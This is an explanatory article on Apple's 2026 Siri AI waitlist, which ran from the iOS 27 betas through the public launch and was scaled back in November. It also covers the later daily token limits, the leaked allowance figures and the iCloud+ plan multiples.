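From June 8 until the first days of November 2026, users had to request Siri AI in Settings and wait for Apple to turn it on. Apple used this waitlist for developers and volunteer testers over the summer and kept it for the general public when iOS 27 came out on September 14.

On June 5, three days before the announcement, MacRumors relayed a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple might put the new Siri features behind a waitlist, as it had in iOS 18.

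### From the update to the first conversation

Joining took only a few taps. In the summer test versions it worked like this, according to Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27 beta has a waitlist for accessing new Siri AI*, and iGeeksBlog:

1. Install iOS 27.
2. Open Settings, go to the Siri menu and tap "Try New Siri."
3. Tap "Join Waitlist" and confirm.
4. Wait for Apple to approve the request.
5. Let the phone download the AI models in the background.

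Apple told users it would notify them when the new Siri was available for their iPhone. They didn't have to do anything else, and they couldn't shorten the wait.

iPhone in Canada's *Downloaded the iOS 27 Beta?* (2026) described Apple as approving requests "manually." It is hard to picture Apple employees reading applications one at a time, especially as a request contained nothing to judge beyond a tap on a button. More likely, someone at Apple decided how many people to let in and software did the rest.

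The download came last, so users could not complete it while they waited for access. MacRumors forum member pdfu, who studied the test versions closely, put it at more than 10 GB per device, roughly in line with the free space Apple requires for Apple Intelligence. On a slow connection, the download could add several hours after a user reached the front of the queue.

Until then the phone kept the old Siri, as Gizmodo warned readers in July, when Apple opened the test version to the public. iDrop News noted in June that users who went back to Settings to check would see only a line confirming that they had joined the list.

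### What "beta" and opting in meant

Until September, iOS 27 was test software and Siri AI was a beta feature inside it. Apple released the finished version of iOS 27 on September 14 but kept Siri AI in beta. People unwilling to install a test version of iOS could now turn on Siri AI.

Unlike most new iPhone features, which appear automatically after an update, Siri AI required owners to opt in. Installing iOS 27 left the old Siri in place, so owners who were happy with it, or who wanted nothing to do with AI, could update without opting in.

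Some users who opted in to the beta reported faults. In *Siri ai not working*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user who had cleared the waitlist a few days earlier complained that the new Siri still did not work. A member of Apple's developer relations team pointed to the list of known issues and added, "We still on beta so you should expect some bug." In another thread, *Siri ai wait time*, an iPhone 17 Pro owner wrote that the phone appeared to be enrolled but the new Siri did not work correctly.

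The download could fail too. In the thread *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*, one tester's installation slowly reached 84 percent, and the owner of an iPhone 15 Pro Max reported the same issue. Another tester, stuck in what they called "limbo," was tempted to turn Siri off and on again to get the earlier version back. Apple's approval had left these testers slightly worse off, at least for a while.

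All of these complaints come from the summer, when the operating system was also unfinished, so some of the faults may have had nothing to do with Siri AI. The complaints show that approval didn't guarantee a working assistant, but because they come from people looking for help, they can't be used to estimate how often it failed.

### The developers' wait

Apple released the first test version shortly after its keynote on June 8. That day, MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* suggested that some of the first developers to update might wait only hours. A few people got in even sooner. PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* reports that its writer waited less than an hour.

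Most of the people posting on Apple's developer forum that week waited longer. In the thread *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, one person had been waiting for 26 hours and another for 41. Several had waited more than 48 hours, including one whose friend had got in within an hour of joining. One compared the wait to queuing online for concert tickets, and some remembered that the iOS 18 waitlist had let them in after about two hours.

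Others waited much longer. In *Siri ai wait time*, the original poster had been on the list for more than nine days, while a friend got access in two. By August, reports usually described a wait of a week or more, though the figures varied. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* said some people had waited up to a week. Lovejoy, in *Prepare to wait for Siri AI access when iOS 27 launches*, wrote that many testers reported one to two weeks.

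These wait times are impressions from forum posts, because nobody outside Apple had measured them. Someone who got in after 40 minutes had little reason to post, which makes the typical wait look longer than it was. But many people posted while they were still waiting, so their figures are minimums, and a reported wait of nine days may have turned into eleven.

The queue may have moved faster for people who joined later. BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* describes a wait of up to 72 hours for its writer, who installed the first test version about a week after it came out.

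Apple had told developers that the new Siri features were available for testing from June 8, and some wanted to start adapting their apps. One who had waited a week wrote in another forum thread, *Siri AI*, that the delay was affecting their work. The developer added that people were anxious because they could not see their position in line, "if there even is one." A week was a small part of the fourteen between the first test version and the public launch, but a wait of unknown length was hard to plan around.

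### What decided who got in first

Apple didn't explain how it chose whom to admit from the waitlist, so testers came up with theories. The most popular was that indexing delayed access. A device that updates to iOS 27 rebuilds its search index, which can take days. The wait began at about the same time, so it was natural to connect the two.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that finishing indexing gave testers access. One tester in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* wrote, on getting access, "Can confirm Indexing is not related." The developer who wrote the thread's accepted answer came to the same conclusion. A third person, in *I’ve been waiting for Siri AI for 48 hours*, had noticed no indexing after the update and was still waiting after 52 hours. If a finished index had been enough to get access, this person should have been among the first to get it.

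Indexing does affect how useful Siri AI is after it arrives, since the assistant can't find a hotel booking that isn't in the index yet. That may be why the theory lasted. Someone who got access the day their phone finished indexing would see a connection, and someone who got it earlier might find it couldn't answer questions about their mail.

The developer who had waited a week thought instead that newer devices were getting through first. They wrote that an iPhone 15 Pro and an iPad with an M1 chip were still on the waitlist even after both had finished indexing. But at least two people in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* were stuck in the queue with an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the top of Apple's range in June, and one of them had asked for access right after the keynote. An iPhone 16 Pro Max owner elsewhere on the forum had waited more than 50 hours. A new phone clearly did not guarantee a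 short wait, though Apple may still have given newer devices a small preference that a few dozen posts would not reveal.

A first-come, first-served queue doesn't fit the reports well either. The accepted answer in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* suggested that people who had joined on the first day should be getting in by then, assuming Apple was working in order. The person answering had waited around 48 hours. But *Siri AI*, written by a developer, mentions people who joined later than others and got in sooner.

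That leaves admission in waves, at random, or both. If Apple let in a random tenth of the people waiting each day, a figure invented for illustration, about one in five would get access within two days, and nearly four in ten would still be waiting after nine. One tester could then wait nine days and a friend two by chance, without a fault in the system or special treatment. Apple would also have no place in line to show anyone. A process of this kind would produce much of what testers described.

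This is still a guess, because Apple could also have run separate queues for different countries or device types, which would look much the same to outside observers.

### Wait estimates in the seventh beta

In late August, pdfu found new waitlist code in the seventh betas of iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. The code was the first strong sign that the public would also have to wait, although iDrop News had expected this in June.

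With the new code, a user who joined the list could get a personal estimate of the wait. The estimate came from Apple's servers, so Apple could change it without a software update. Apple could lengthen the estimate if more people signed up than expected, or shorten it if it added servers. The phone would get a notification once access was ready.

This would have been an improvement on the summer, when testers knew only that they had joined the waitlist. It still would not have told people how many others were ahead of them, and Apple could have revised the estimate at will. The code showed that Apple had built the system, but not whether Apple would use it. eWeek's *Apple’s AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) noted on August 26 that Apple had not confirmed a waitlist for the launch. It also warned against using the testers' waits of one or two weeks to predict waits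 at launch, because far more people would be trying to get in.

The most popular reader comment on MacRumors was a joke from someone who planned to leave Siri switched off: "you're welcome everyone, you just moved up one place in line." Another reader complained that testers would get no reward for helping Apple find faults. A commenter named pdfu replied that they did get one, since anyone who already had Siri AI would not have to rejoin the waitlist.

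### The public launch

The waitlist was in place on September 14. AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) described Siri AI as "open for business" but said interested users would have to join the waitlist first. The button in Settings was now labeled "Try Siri AI (Beta)," and people who had turned Siri off might have to turn it on first. Otherwise the procedure was much the same as in the summer.

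A week later, the waitlist was still delaying access to Siri AI. On September 21, Wankhede (2026) wrote in Engadget's *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* that readers might have to wait a bit longer to use it properly.

*How Long Does The New Siri AI Take To Activate* (deCourville, September 26, 2026) has the fullest account of the waits. Some Reddit users had waited more than 24 hours, and others up to 48. Someone on Apple's community forum reported six days. The article's summary gives a wait of a few hours to nearly a week, but the body text gives "several weeks." The longer figure can't be right for the public launch, which was only twelve days before the article, but it may include people who joined during the summer test.

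If the waits did range from hours to six days, the public generally waited less than the testers had, despite eWeek's reasonable concern about the larger crowd. Apple had three months to prepare. The crowd was also smaller than the number of iPhones might suggest, because many owners didn't qualify and Siri AI went only to people who asked for it.

The personal wait estimates don't seem to have helped much. deCourville wrote that it was unclear how long people would be on the list, which suggests that not every user had a reliable estimate. One Reddit user who contacted Apple learned that its representative could not see the waitlist and had nothing to add.

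deCourville also brought back the indexing theory. iPhones that were still rebuilding their search index showed a banner reading "Optimizing Search and Siri," and the article called this a likely reason for the six-day wait. It offered no evidence that one caused the other, and the testers' experience in June suggests that it didn't. A long index and a long wait can easily fall in the same week.

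### Why Apple used a queue

As of late August, Apple had not given capacity as the reason for the waitlist, according to eWeek. Others had plenty of suggestions.

Most people assumed that Apple was protecting its servers. Within hours of the announcement, a MacRumors reader wrote that Apple was going slowly so as "to not overload data centers," and deCourville found the same suspicion on Reddit in September. The idea makes sense, because the load on Apple's servers depends on how many people have Siri AI, how many requests each of them sends and how much work each request takes. A daily limit controls the number of requests per person, while a waitlist controls the number of people, which is the more urgent concern in launch week.

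Lovejoy wrote that Apple probably used the waitlist in the test versions to see how much people used Siri AI and work out how many servers it would need. PhoneArena gave nearly the same reason, with the word "reportedly" but no named source, so this is also best treated as informed guesswork.

Lovejoy's explanation fits the summer better than the fall. Developers and volunteers are few compared with the public, and a company expecting to serve tens of millions of people by September could presumably have served them in June. Making them wait up to two weeks makes more sense if Apple wanted to admit one group and measure what it did before admitting the next. Apple could also have been short of servers then, since it may not have had much of its new capacity in Google's data centers running yet.

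By September, Apple had three months of measurements, but only from testers. A waitlist at launch would have let Apple check its forecast before giving everyone access.

Apple may also have used the waitlist to control quality. Companies often release software in stages so that a serious fault reaches thousands of people instead of millions, and the summer's complaints show that Siri AI had faults. But Apple largely dropped the waitlist in November, while Siri AI was still a beta. Apple may have decided that the product was good enough to release widely without removing the beta label, but the timing makes quality a less convincing main reason for the waitlist.

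pdfu thought the waitlist helped Apple manage the downloads as well as the traffic to its servers. At 10 GB each, a million new users would have to download 10 million GB. That sounds like a lot, but Apple regularly sends iOS updates of several gigabytes to far more devices without making anyone join a list. Downloads were probably a minor concern at most.

Another MacRumors reader guessed in June that enrolling a device with Private Cloud Compute took a long time. The PhoneArena writer waited less than an hour, which makes this unlikely unless enrollment was far slower for some devices than for others.

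Apple came closest to explaining the waitlist in November, when it wrote that the waitlist would now apply only at times of high demand. This supports the capacity theory, since high demand would require a waitlist only if Apple's capacity were limited. But Apple was describing when it would use the waitlist from then on, and didn't explain why it had needed one in June or September.

### Whether anyone reached a usage limit

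Apple's September statements left it unclear whether the daily limits already applied at launch. Users' experience might have settled this, but reports of anyone reaching a cap between September 14 and mid-November are hard to find.

People complained at length about waiting two days for Siri AI, and most of them would probably have complained again if it had then stopped answering in the middle of the afternoon. There were no such complaints, so whatever limits Apple had in place probably did not affect many people.

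Daily limits may still have existed. *Apple Removes Siri AI Waitlist in iOS 27, Making Access Easier* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that in early November, Apple's updated documentation still described certain server-based features as subject to daily usage limits, with paid access to follow. *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) later reported a leak that put the free allowance before the 27.3 release at 320 requests per device per day. Someone awake for 16 hours would have to make a request every three minutes to use that up. If the leaked figure is right and Apple was enforcing it, users could have had a daily limit from the first day without knowing.

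Some people may also have reached a limit without realizing it. Apple had said that a feature might keep working with reduced functions instead of stopping, and users could have mistaken a sudden drop in quality for another bug in the beta.

Apple released the second beta of iOS 27.3 on November 16. It gave each device a free daily allowance for features that run on Apple's servers, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026).

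### The end of the routine wait

By then the waitlist had mostly gone. Apple made the change by editing its support page on how to get Siri AI, without announcing it. *Siri AIの順番待ちリスト、原則廃止に。需要が集中したときのみ適用* (2026), a report by the Japanese technology site 男子ハック, dates the edit to November 2 in its introduction and November 3 in its main text. 9to5Mac reported the edit on November 4.

Apple had previously written on the page that turning on Siri AI "will add you to a waitlist." It revised this to say that Siri AI "will begin to download automatically" after the user opts in, with a waitlist only "during time of high demand" and wait times that could vary, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Waitlist Now Limited to Times of 'High Demand,' Says Apple* (2026).

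The change came seven weeks after the public launch and about a week after Apple added more languages on October 26. The timing suggests that Apple was no longer worried about server capacity. New languages bring in new users, and a company short of capacity would more likely have kept the waitlist until it saw how many joined. The initial rush for Siri AI had probably passed as well.

As before, users had to opt in by opening the Siri menu in Settings and tapping "Try Siri AI (Beta)". They then chose a voice for Siri, recorded a few phrases so that it could recognize their voices, and went through the privacy settings. Siri AI was still a beta, and the device, language and region requirements still applied.

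Vegvari's headline that Apple had removed the waitlist was a little too strong, since the article noted that it could return. Apple didn't say how much demand would count as high. The days after Christmas, when many people set up new iPhones, would be an obvious time for the waitlist to come back.

The new wording seemed accurate for the time being. AppleInsider got "instant access" when it tried Siri AI on the morning of Friday, November 6, according to *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026).

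## The limits and iCloud+ allowances published in November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Apple rewrote the support article where it had announced the limits in September. Siri AI would stay free up to a daily limit, and certain iCloud+ plans would raise that limit starting with the 27.3 software update, which was then in testing. Apple gave each plan's increase as a multiple of the free allowance but did not publish the allowance itself. Ten days later, a developer who had examined the test version of iOS 27.3 put the free allowance at 20 "tokens" a day, enough for about ten questions.

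### What Apple changed in the support article

In September, Apple wrote that it would introduce limits "in the future" and sell more access "for a fee." In the November version, which Hackett quotes, Apple wrote that it "implements daily usage limits," and it replaced the mention of a fee with "eligible iCloud+ plans." Someone who already pays for a large enough plan will therefore get the higher limits without a separate charge.

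Apple tied only the increased access to the 27.3 release, though Gizchina reported that the limits themselves would start then. The leaked allowance of 320 requests a day before 27.3 also suggests that Apple already had a limit.

Apple now sorts the features into four categories:

- Siri AI
- Image Playground and the photo editing tools
- Apple's cloud models in Shortcuts
- other developers' apps that call Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute

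As in September, Apple wrote that the list was incomplete. Each device has its own limit in each category, so someone who reaches the Siri AI limit on an iPhone can still edit photos there or use Siri AI on a Mac.

The categories matter most for pictures. In September, Apple listed Image Playground and the photo tools as separate features, each apparently with its own limit. If they now share one, a person who edits many photos in the morning may not be able to use Image Playground that evening. Hackett says the limits apply to each feature, while Khan (2026), in *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited*, says they apply to each category. The figures from the beta support Khan's reading, because they give one allowance for both image functions.

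Other developers' apps also form a single category, which suggests that they share an allowance too. If so, heavy use of one app could use up the allowance for the others.

### What stops at the limit and when it returns

Apple calls the free limit for Siri AI "generous." A user who reaches it gets a notification. Siri then still handles what Apple calls everyday requests, but advanced requests pause until the limit resets or the user moves to an eligible iCloud+ plan.

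Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* reproduces Apple's examples, which show roughly how everyday requests differ from advanced ones. "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street" is an everyday request, because the user supplies the whole message and Siri only has to send it. Asking Siri to text Mark the address and tell him when to leave home is an advanced request, because Siri has to find the address, estimate the travel time and work backward from the start of the party. Putting a summary of a travel note into an email draft also counts as advanced.

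Setting timers and creating calendar events never count toward the limit, according to Hackett. A user who has reached the limit can still add a dentist's appointment, but probably can't ask Siri to read the clinic's last three emails and find a free afternoon. Velasco (2026), in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap*, expected the change to feel like a significant downgrade to people used to the conversational version.

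The September article did not specify the length of the "time out period" after which a feature would return. According to Khan, Apple now resets the limits around midnight in the user's time zone, and unused requests do not carry over to the next day. Someone who has signed out of their Apple Account gets a new allowance after about 24 hours.

A traveler's allowance renews according to the time zone of the region where they registered their Apple Account, so a visitor to New York with a Japanese account would get a new allowance at 10 a.m. in winter. The rule is less clear for countries with several time zones, such as the United States. For families that share a plan, the allowance renews according to the time zone of the person who bought it. A student in California on a plan bought by a parent in New York would get a new allowance at 9 p.m.

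### The plans and their prices

The table combines the multiples in Apple's article with the US monthly prices that Velasco lists, plus the price of the 50 GB plan. According to Gizchina, Apple did not raise its prices when it added the AI allowances.

| Plan | US price per month | Siri AI and other limited features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (5 GB) | $0 | Standard device limit | Not available |
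| iCloud+ 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard device limit | Not available |
| iCloud+ 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times the standard limit | Available |
| iCloud+ 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access |
| iCloud+ 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access |
| iCloud+ 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access |

The cheapest iCloud+ plan with a higher limit is the 200 GB plan, at $2.99 a month, so the "most" iCloud+ plans Apple referred to in June are four of the five. Someone on the 50 GB plan can double their allowance by paying two dollars more a month. In July, MacRumors relayed Mark Gurman's remark that 2 TB plans would have higher limits. He was right, but the remark might have led customers to expect to pay $9.99 a month for any increase.

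The last column of the November table contains a restriction that Apple had not announced in September. Users on the free and 50 GB plans can't call AFM Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable server model, from Shortcuts. Apple reserves no other item in the table entirely for paying customers.

A plan of 200 GB or more adds a shared pool rather than multiplying the limit on every device, and a device uses the pool only after it has used up its own free allowance. iMore's *I'd be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) explains that family members who share the plan also share the pool. The multiples are therefore given as "up to" figures, and a subscriber can count on the full multiple only if they have one device and nobody else is using the plan.

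Apple does not offer the Siri AI increase in Brazil, the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to iMore. The exclusion of Brazil and South Korea is awkward because Apple had scheduled Siri AI in Portuguese and Korean for October. Regulators or lawmakers in all four places have challenged Apple's control over the iPhone, which may be part of the reason, but that is a guess. Gizchina also lists Canada as an exception because the cheapest paid plan there brings no increase, but Apple's own table shows that the cheapest plan brings no increase anywhere.

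### Who found the 20 tokens

The developer pdfu, who had found the waitlist code in August, published the daily limits on November 26 after examining the second developer beta of iOS 27.3, according to *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The report lists the free allowance for Siri AI as 20 tokens per device per day.

Marteklas (2026), in *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy*, credits a Reddit user who analyzed the system logs of the matching Mac beta. This user may be pdfu under another name. If not, two people working on different Apple systems found the same number, which would make it more reliable.

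The figures also fit Apple's table. Marteklas lists the shared pools as 20 extra units for the 200 GB plan, 80 for 2 TB, 180 for 6 TB and 380 for 12 TB. With the device's own 20 units included, the totals are 2, 5, 10 and 20 times the free allowance. This is a weak test, since anyone with the number 20 and Apple's table could calculate the rest, but a mismatch would have been a reason to doubt the leak.

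These numbers are also more credible because pdfu's August finding about the waitlist proved right. But they all come from beta software, and Apple has not confirmed any of them and could change them before the release.

### What a token pays for

Each of Apple's tokens lets a device make one request to Private Cloud Compute, however long the text. Most writing about AI uses "token" to mean a fragment of text, often part of a word, and companies charge developers by the number of these fragments their models read and write.

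Apple needs the passes because it has to count people's requests without finding out what they asked. The process works like this, according to 凤凰网:

1. Before the iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it contacts a separate Token Granting Service.
2. This service knows who the user is and checks how much of the allowance remains. It does not receive the question.
3. It sends the phone a batch of single-use tokens, usually five for a feature with a limit.
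4. The phone stores the batch and spends a token each time it makes a request to Private Cloud Compute. The token proves that the user has allowance left without revealing who the user is.

This design probably explains why some questions use more tokens than others. The service that counts the tokens has no access to the question, so it can't base the count on difficulty. But a hard question often requires several requests to the servers: one to plan the task, another after the phone has run a search, and perhaps another to write the answer. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) gives pdfu's example of asking Siri to find a bookshop that is open now, which uses two tokens. More complex tasks can use three.

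The free allowance covers ten questions a day if each uses two tokens, or about one every hour and a half for someone awake for 16 hours. If each question uses three tokens, the allowance covers six, with two tokens left over.

Marteklas reports that in the beta, starting a new conversation with Siri AI used at least one unit, even if the user sent nothing. Someone who opened and closed the assistant 20 times would use up the allowance without asking anything. Marteklas suggested this might be a fault in the test version.

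The beta also contained allowances for the other categories. The table lists them in tokens per device per day, beside Marteklas's figures for the free allowances in the previous release.

| Category | Free, 27.2 | Free, 27.3 beta | One device on the 2 TB plan, 27.3 beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 100 |
| Image Playground and photo editing | 120 | 10 | 50 |
| Apple's cloud models in Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 25 |
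| Other developers' apps | No figure | 5 | 25 |

The Siri AI figure fell by 94 percent, the image figure by 92 percent, and the Shortcuts figure by 96 percent. A shortcut that summarized the day's appointments each morning would still work, but one that summarized every incoming work email would stop early in the day.

The real cut may be larger than these percentages. Marteklas describes the 320 as queries and the 20 as units, and one query can use two or more units. If the old system counted each question once, a free user went from 320 questions a day to about ten, a cut of 97 percent. If both figures count trips to the servers, the cut is 94 percent. Few people could have used 320 of either, so the percentage overstates most users' loss, but ten questions a day is few enough for an ordinary user to notice.

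### What the paid plans would add

If Apple's multiples apply to 20 tokens, one device would get 40 tokens a day on the 200 GB plan, 100 on 2 TB, 200 on 6 TB and 400 on 12 TB. At two tokens a question, that is 20 to 200 questions a day.

For someone buying a plan only for Siri AI, the 2 TB plan is the best value. It costs about 12 cents a month for each extra daily token, compared with 15 cents on the 200 GB plan, 16 cents on the 12 TB plan and 17 cents on the 6 TB plan. These differences are small, and someone who needs only 15 questions a day has no reason to pay for 50.

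Each device adds its own free tokens to the total. Marteklas gives the example of someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac on the 2 TB plan, who gets 20 tokens from each device and 80 from the plan, for a total of 140 a day. In 27.2, the same three devices had 960. One device can't use another's free tokens, so someone who rarely picks up the iPad has 120 in practice.

The batches could also waste some of the shared pool. Tokens stay on the device that requested them, so if the iPad takes five from the pool and uses one, the iPhone presumably can't use the other four. This might matter on a 200 GB plan, where the whole pool is four batches, but it hardly matters on a 2 TB plan.

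Sharing the iCloud+ allowance would affect families most. Five people with their own iPhones would still get 20 free tokens each, but on a 200 GB plan they would share another 20. Split evenly, that is four each, or two more questions a day, though one heavy user could use up the whole pool before the day ended.

AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) described the cuts as applying to everyone, including people who pay for iCloud+. One exception may be someone with a single device on the 12 TB plan, which costs $59.99 a month. They would have 400 tokens, more than the 320 that every free user had in 27.2, but if the old figure counted questions, they would also have less than before.

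Gizchina relays that Mahmoud Itani, a Macworld writer on the 2 TB plan, hit the cap after a handful of fairly light tasks, which the leaked numbers don't easily explain. Even at three tokens per question, 100 tokens should have covered at least 30 questions. Perhaps the beta had not yet applied the increase to Itani's account. Light tasks may also use more tokens than pdfu's bookshop example suggests, or Apple may have lowered the limit at the time. One person's experience can't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that 100 tokens will always cover 50 questions.

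The allowances may also work differently by region. According to Gizchina, pdfu found separate budgets for each category in 16 regions, including the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Mexico, while devices in places like the UK drew tokens in batches from a general pool. This fits Apple's decision not to sell the Siri AI increase in the UK, where there would be no separate Siri AI budget for a plan to multiply.

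### Reactions to the paid scheme

Much of the criticism was that Apple didn't publish how many requests each plan allows. Hackett called Apple's table a "Bezos chart," after the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, whose company was known for showing investors graphs without figures. A customer can see that the 6 TB plan offers twice as much as the 2 TB plan, but not whether that means 20 requests or 2,000. Gizchina thought it fair to charge heavy users, since servers cost money, but not to hide the numbers.

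Customers would not have known exactly what they were buying even if Apple had published a number, because the limits can still change with demand and every multiple in the table is an "up to" figure. A subscriber could pay for five times the standard limit, get less on a busy day, and have no way to check.

In September, Apple could have argued that it didn't yet know how much the public would use Siri AI. By mid-November it had two months of public use to go by, and the beta apparently already contained a figure. If Apple wanted to test that figure before committing to it, it could have said so. Saying so would have been more useful to customers than the word "generous," which is hard to reconcile with ten questions a day.

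Others objected to paying for an assistant they didn't think was good enough. Viticci was not surprised that Apple had followed the rest of the industry in limiting cloud models, but he found it a little funny to ration models that were "quite bad" next to the best available. A Reddit user quoted by iMore wrote that if Apple was going to meter its AI, it should at least make it work. Gizchina made a similar point about HomeView, Apple's home display, on which early reviewers found that Siri AI still failed at some basic tasks.

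Some owners thought they had already paid by buying the hardware. "What are we paying extra for the hardware for at this point?" asked another Reddit user. iMore points out that Apple has not added a charge for the hardware, but the complaint is understandable. Apple required a recent phone partly so that some of the AI could run on it, yet harder requests depend on a daily allowance. A third user asked why there were limits at all if requests could run locally. Apple limits the features that use its servers, but owners can't choose to keep a request on the phone to save a token.

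The link to storage is harder to judge. When Apple first announced it, MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* (2026) described iCloud+ as a plan that people bought to stop storage warnings on their iPhone, and to which Apple was now adding a second purpose. The two purposes don't fit together very well. A photographer may need 6 TB for pictures and hardly ever speak to Siri, while a student with a nearly empty iCloud account may want 50 questions a day and has to buy 2 TB of storage to get them. Apple could have sold the AI allowance separately, but then the photographer would have had to pay extra for what now comes with the plan.

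Apfelpatient, a small Apple blog, made the case for the arrangement in June. It argued that ChatGPT and Gemini require separate, comparatively expensive subscriptions for their advanced features, whereas Apple adds its AI to a plan that many customers already understand and use. These customers don't have to sign up for anything new, and those who already pay for 200 GB or more get the increase at no extra cost. The first step up is also cheap, at $2.99 a month. Siri itself is free, so nobody has to pay to set a timer or send a text.

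How good a deal this is depends on the free allowance, as Apfelpatient noted at the time. With 320 requests a day, iCloud+ would have been an extra for a few very heavy users. With 20 tokens, many more people would have a reason to pay or to look elsewhere. Marteklas thought Apple was giving users the best possible reason to open a competitor's app. That is a real risk for Apple, because anyone who runs out during the day can ask another company's chatbot on the same phone.

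Many people may never run out. "I'd be mad about this if I used Siri," one Reddit user wrote, and others said they mainly used it for timers and alarms, which don't count toward the limit. Another doubted that people used Siri often enough to exhaust even the reported allowances. iMore cautions that the discussion was not a representative survey. The free version works best for people who use Siri only for tasks like timers and alarms. People who took up Siri AI as Apple had advertised it are likely to run out.

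### Whether 27.3 had arrived

iOS 27.3 was still in beta on December 2, when iMore reported the reactions. Apple had not given a release date in November, and Gizchina expected the update in December. Viticci placed the limits in 2027, possibly because of Apple's phrase "the 2027 software releases."

Until 27.3 comes out, upgrading to a larger iCloud+ plan adds storage but doesn't increase the Siri AI allowance. Free users may get much less Siri AI under 27.3 than they have now. Staying on 27.2 might not preserve the old allowance for long, since Apple grants the tokens from its own servers and could apply the new limits to older software too.
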